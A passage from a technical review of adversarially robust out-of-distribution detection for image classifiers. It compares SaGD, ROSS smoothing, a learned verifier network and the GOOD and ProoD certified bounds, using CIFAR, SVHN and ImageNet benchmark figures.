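| SaGD | 22.5% | 28.7% | 50.9% | 48.3% |

SaGD seems to detect almost as well under attack as without it, and on CIFAR-100 it does better. That improvement is a reason to distrust the test, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack should never improve detection. SaGD's designers used five standard attacks from a public toolbox, with ten steps each. Such attacks target a classifier's outputs, whereas SaGD's score is a distance between features. One of the attacks did not change ATD's CIFAR-100 results at all.

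SaGD's results therefore provide little evidence about its robustness to an attacker who knows the score, but they do help separate the effects of its parts. Removing adversarial training raised FPR95 under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 28.7% to 73.2%. Removing the flattening step raised it only to 30.9%, but raised FPR95 on unaltered images from 22.5% to 30.3%, so flattening seems to help mainly when images are unaltered.

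### Smoothing a score without retraining

A developer who cannot retrain the classifier can try to steady its score. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, present ROSS, which adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and scores each copy with an existing method such as MSP or energy. It takes the median score m and the typical distance s of the scores from that median. If t is a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, the final score is

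min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/s)

With t = 0.6, λ = 0.05 and m = 0.8, an input scores 1.0 if s is 0.05 and 1.8 if s is 0.01. An input whose median is below t gets no bonus, however stable it is.

The amount of noise sets the balance between detection performance with and without an attack. These AUROCs are for CIFAR-10, with GEN as the underlying score and the attack applied to the unfamiliar images.

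| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Plain GEN fell to 24.1% at a budget of 4/255 and 3.5% at 8/255. Smoothing therefore helps a great deal at 4/255, but at 8/255 it only raises the detector to roughly chance. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS stayed below 45% at 8/255.

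Stoica and colleagues ran these attacks against the underlying score rather than ROSS, arguing that this gives the attacker the cleanest gradient. In one test they attacked ROSS itself, averaging gradients over five noisy copies with a budget of 4/255. This attack was less effective, leaving ROSS's AUROC about three points higher than the simpler attack did. Their argument may be right, but the direct attack may also have been badly tuned.

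The idea that unfamiliar inputs have less stable scores also has limited support. Used alone, with GEN as the underlying score, stability had an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, unfamiliar images usually had more stable scores than familiar ones. ROSS did almost exactly as well as the median alone on those two datasets, so the median probably accounts for most of its performance.

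### A second network that checks the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier alone and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. If the classifier chooses class ŷ, the suspicion score is

1 − v_ŷ(x)

where v is the list of the verifier's softmax outputs. During training, an attack at 8/255 searches for an image u that the classifier assigns to a wrong class r and on which the verifier loses sight of the true class y. It minimises

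−log p_r(u) + log v_y(u)

plus a small term that makes the classifier's internal activations resemble those of a real member of class r. The verifier then learns to give u its true label.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their verifier and several simpler detectors, each with its own detector-aware attack. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

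| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, L∞ attack | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L∞ attack | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, L∞ attack | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

More than half of the attacks still got past the verifier, but the simpler detectors did far worse. Two stronger L∞ attacks that the verifier had not trained on did no better than PGD. The improvement comes from training on attacks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the verifier accepted 99.8% of attacks without this training and 53.8% with it. The activation term in the paper's title did not make the verifier more robust, and leaving it out lowered the acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%.

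The L2 results look like another case of robustness that covers only the training attack, but the attack budgets also differ. On a 32 × 32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. The L2 attack was allowed a distance of up to 3, so it could make every change that the L∞ attack could make, and larger ones. STL-10's original images have nine times as many pixels, so an L2 limit of 3 is much tighter there, which may explain the better result.

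### Bounding the confidence over a whole neighbourhood

In all these tests, the defence's designers chose the attacks, and a better attack may do more damage. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports breaking two published defences with better-adapted attacks. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proved upper bound on the confidence that any change within the budget could produce.

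*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) computes such bounds with a method called GOOD. The method starts with an interval for each pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out an interval for every unit, layer by layer. To find a unit's upper limit, it combines positive weights with the inputs' upper limits and negative weights with their lower limits. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.29 and 0.31, its value is at most 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and at least 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67.

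At the last layer, the method bounds how far each class's logit can exceed every other. If D_kl is the upper bound on z_k − z_l, then no image in the neighbourhood can have an MSP above

the largest value, over classes k, of 1 / (exp(−D_k1) + … + exp(−D_kK))

where D_kk is 0. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, the confidence cannot exceed 22.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues give this same figure as the guarantee for a photograph of a chimpanzee, when each pixel value may change by up to 0.01. A network trained with outlier exposure was unsure about the original chimpanzee but became overconfident within the same budget. An ACET network stayed unsure under attack, but without any guarantee.

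GOOD minimises these bounds during training on 50 million web images. Some of those images show CIFAR-10's own classes, and forcing low confidence around them would also lower confidence on familiar images. A variant therefore applies the bound only to the easiest outliers, for example 80% of them, and uses ordinary outlier training on the rest.

A certificate of this kind covers one unfamiliar image and its neighbourhood. The developer can compute it for any test image, including images from datasets not used in training, but the bound may be too high to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the bounds were also low on new datasets. Their perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, and the last is less than a third of the 8/255 used in HALO's tests.

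### Why certified figures fall below measured ones

Replacing each unfamiliar image's confidence with its upper bound gives a guaranteed AUROC. The AUROC under the worst possible attack is at least this high and no higher than the AUROC measured under the attacks that someone has tried.

Part of the gap arises because intervals treat units as if they varied independently. If two units both output the same pixel value, their difference is always zero, but with ε = 0.01 their intervals allow a difference of up to 0.02. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks. Training for low bounds reduces the slack. Meinke and colleagues note that other researchers certified ACET networks, which were not trained for low bounds, and obtained much weaker guarantees than GOOD's.

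Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, limits interval bounds to one small task. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar, and the system combines it with any classifier:

p_k(x) = q(x) × (classifier's probability for class k) + (1 − q(x)) / K

If q_max is the certified upper limit of q around an unfamiliar image, no class's probability can exceed

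1/K + q_max (K − 1)/K

The bound assumes that the attacker has made the classifier completely certain. With ten classes and q_max = 0.5, the bound is 55%. If the strongest attack found raises the classifier's own confidence to only 30%, with q at 0.5, the measured confidence is 20%. Lowering the bound to the chimpanzee's 22.7% would require a q_max of about 0.14.

ProoD also removes overconfidence far from the data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU features it receives are never negative. Larger features can therefore only lower q, which pushes every class's probability towards 1/K.

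The operator can add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output, which multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by exp(Δ). With Δ = 2, a probability q of 0.2 becomes 0.65. The discriminator trains as though half of all inputs were unfamiliar, so q tends to be low. A low q makes the guarantees strong but can hurt ordinary detection. Raising Δ helps ordinary detection but weakens the guarantees. Meinke and colleagues choose Δ after training because, if Δ were learned, training would make it large and the guarantees would be lost.

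### Training time, accuracy and coverage

A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes for every image it alters. HALO attacks the familiar images as well as the outliers, so its training takes more than ten times the computation of plain outlier exposure. Interval bounds take much less computation per image, since computing them resembles an ordinary forward pass, but training with them is unstable and needs a gradual increase in ε. ROSS needs no training but adds computation each time the detector is used. Its 25 passes, run in parallel on one graphics processor, raised the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

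How much accuracy a method loses depends mostly on whether it tries to protect familiar images. ACET alters only noise, and its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, against 8.9% for ordinary training. The verifier has to label altered familiar images correctly, and it labelled 85.7% of unaltered ones correctly, against 93.4% for the classifier it checks. The system still releases the classifier's labels, so the verifier's lower accuracy weakens the check but doesn't add wrong labels. In HALO, giving more weight to the outliers improved detection but slightly lowered accuracy.

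Bitterwolf and colleagues describe GOOD's loss of accuracy as small. Meinke and colleagues object that its 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below what larger networks reach, and that GOOD uses more memory than a ResNet-50 and does not scale to ImageNet. ProoD avoids most of these drawbacks because its classifier can have any design.

Neither certificate covers altered familiar images, so an attacker can still use them to cause false alarms or wrong labels. This omission helps explain how ProoD can provide its guarantee with almost no loss in performance, because Tramèr's plausibility check, which links robust detection to robust classification, applies only to attacks that start from familiar images.
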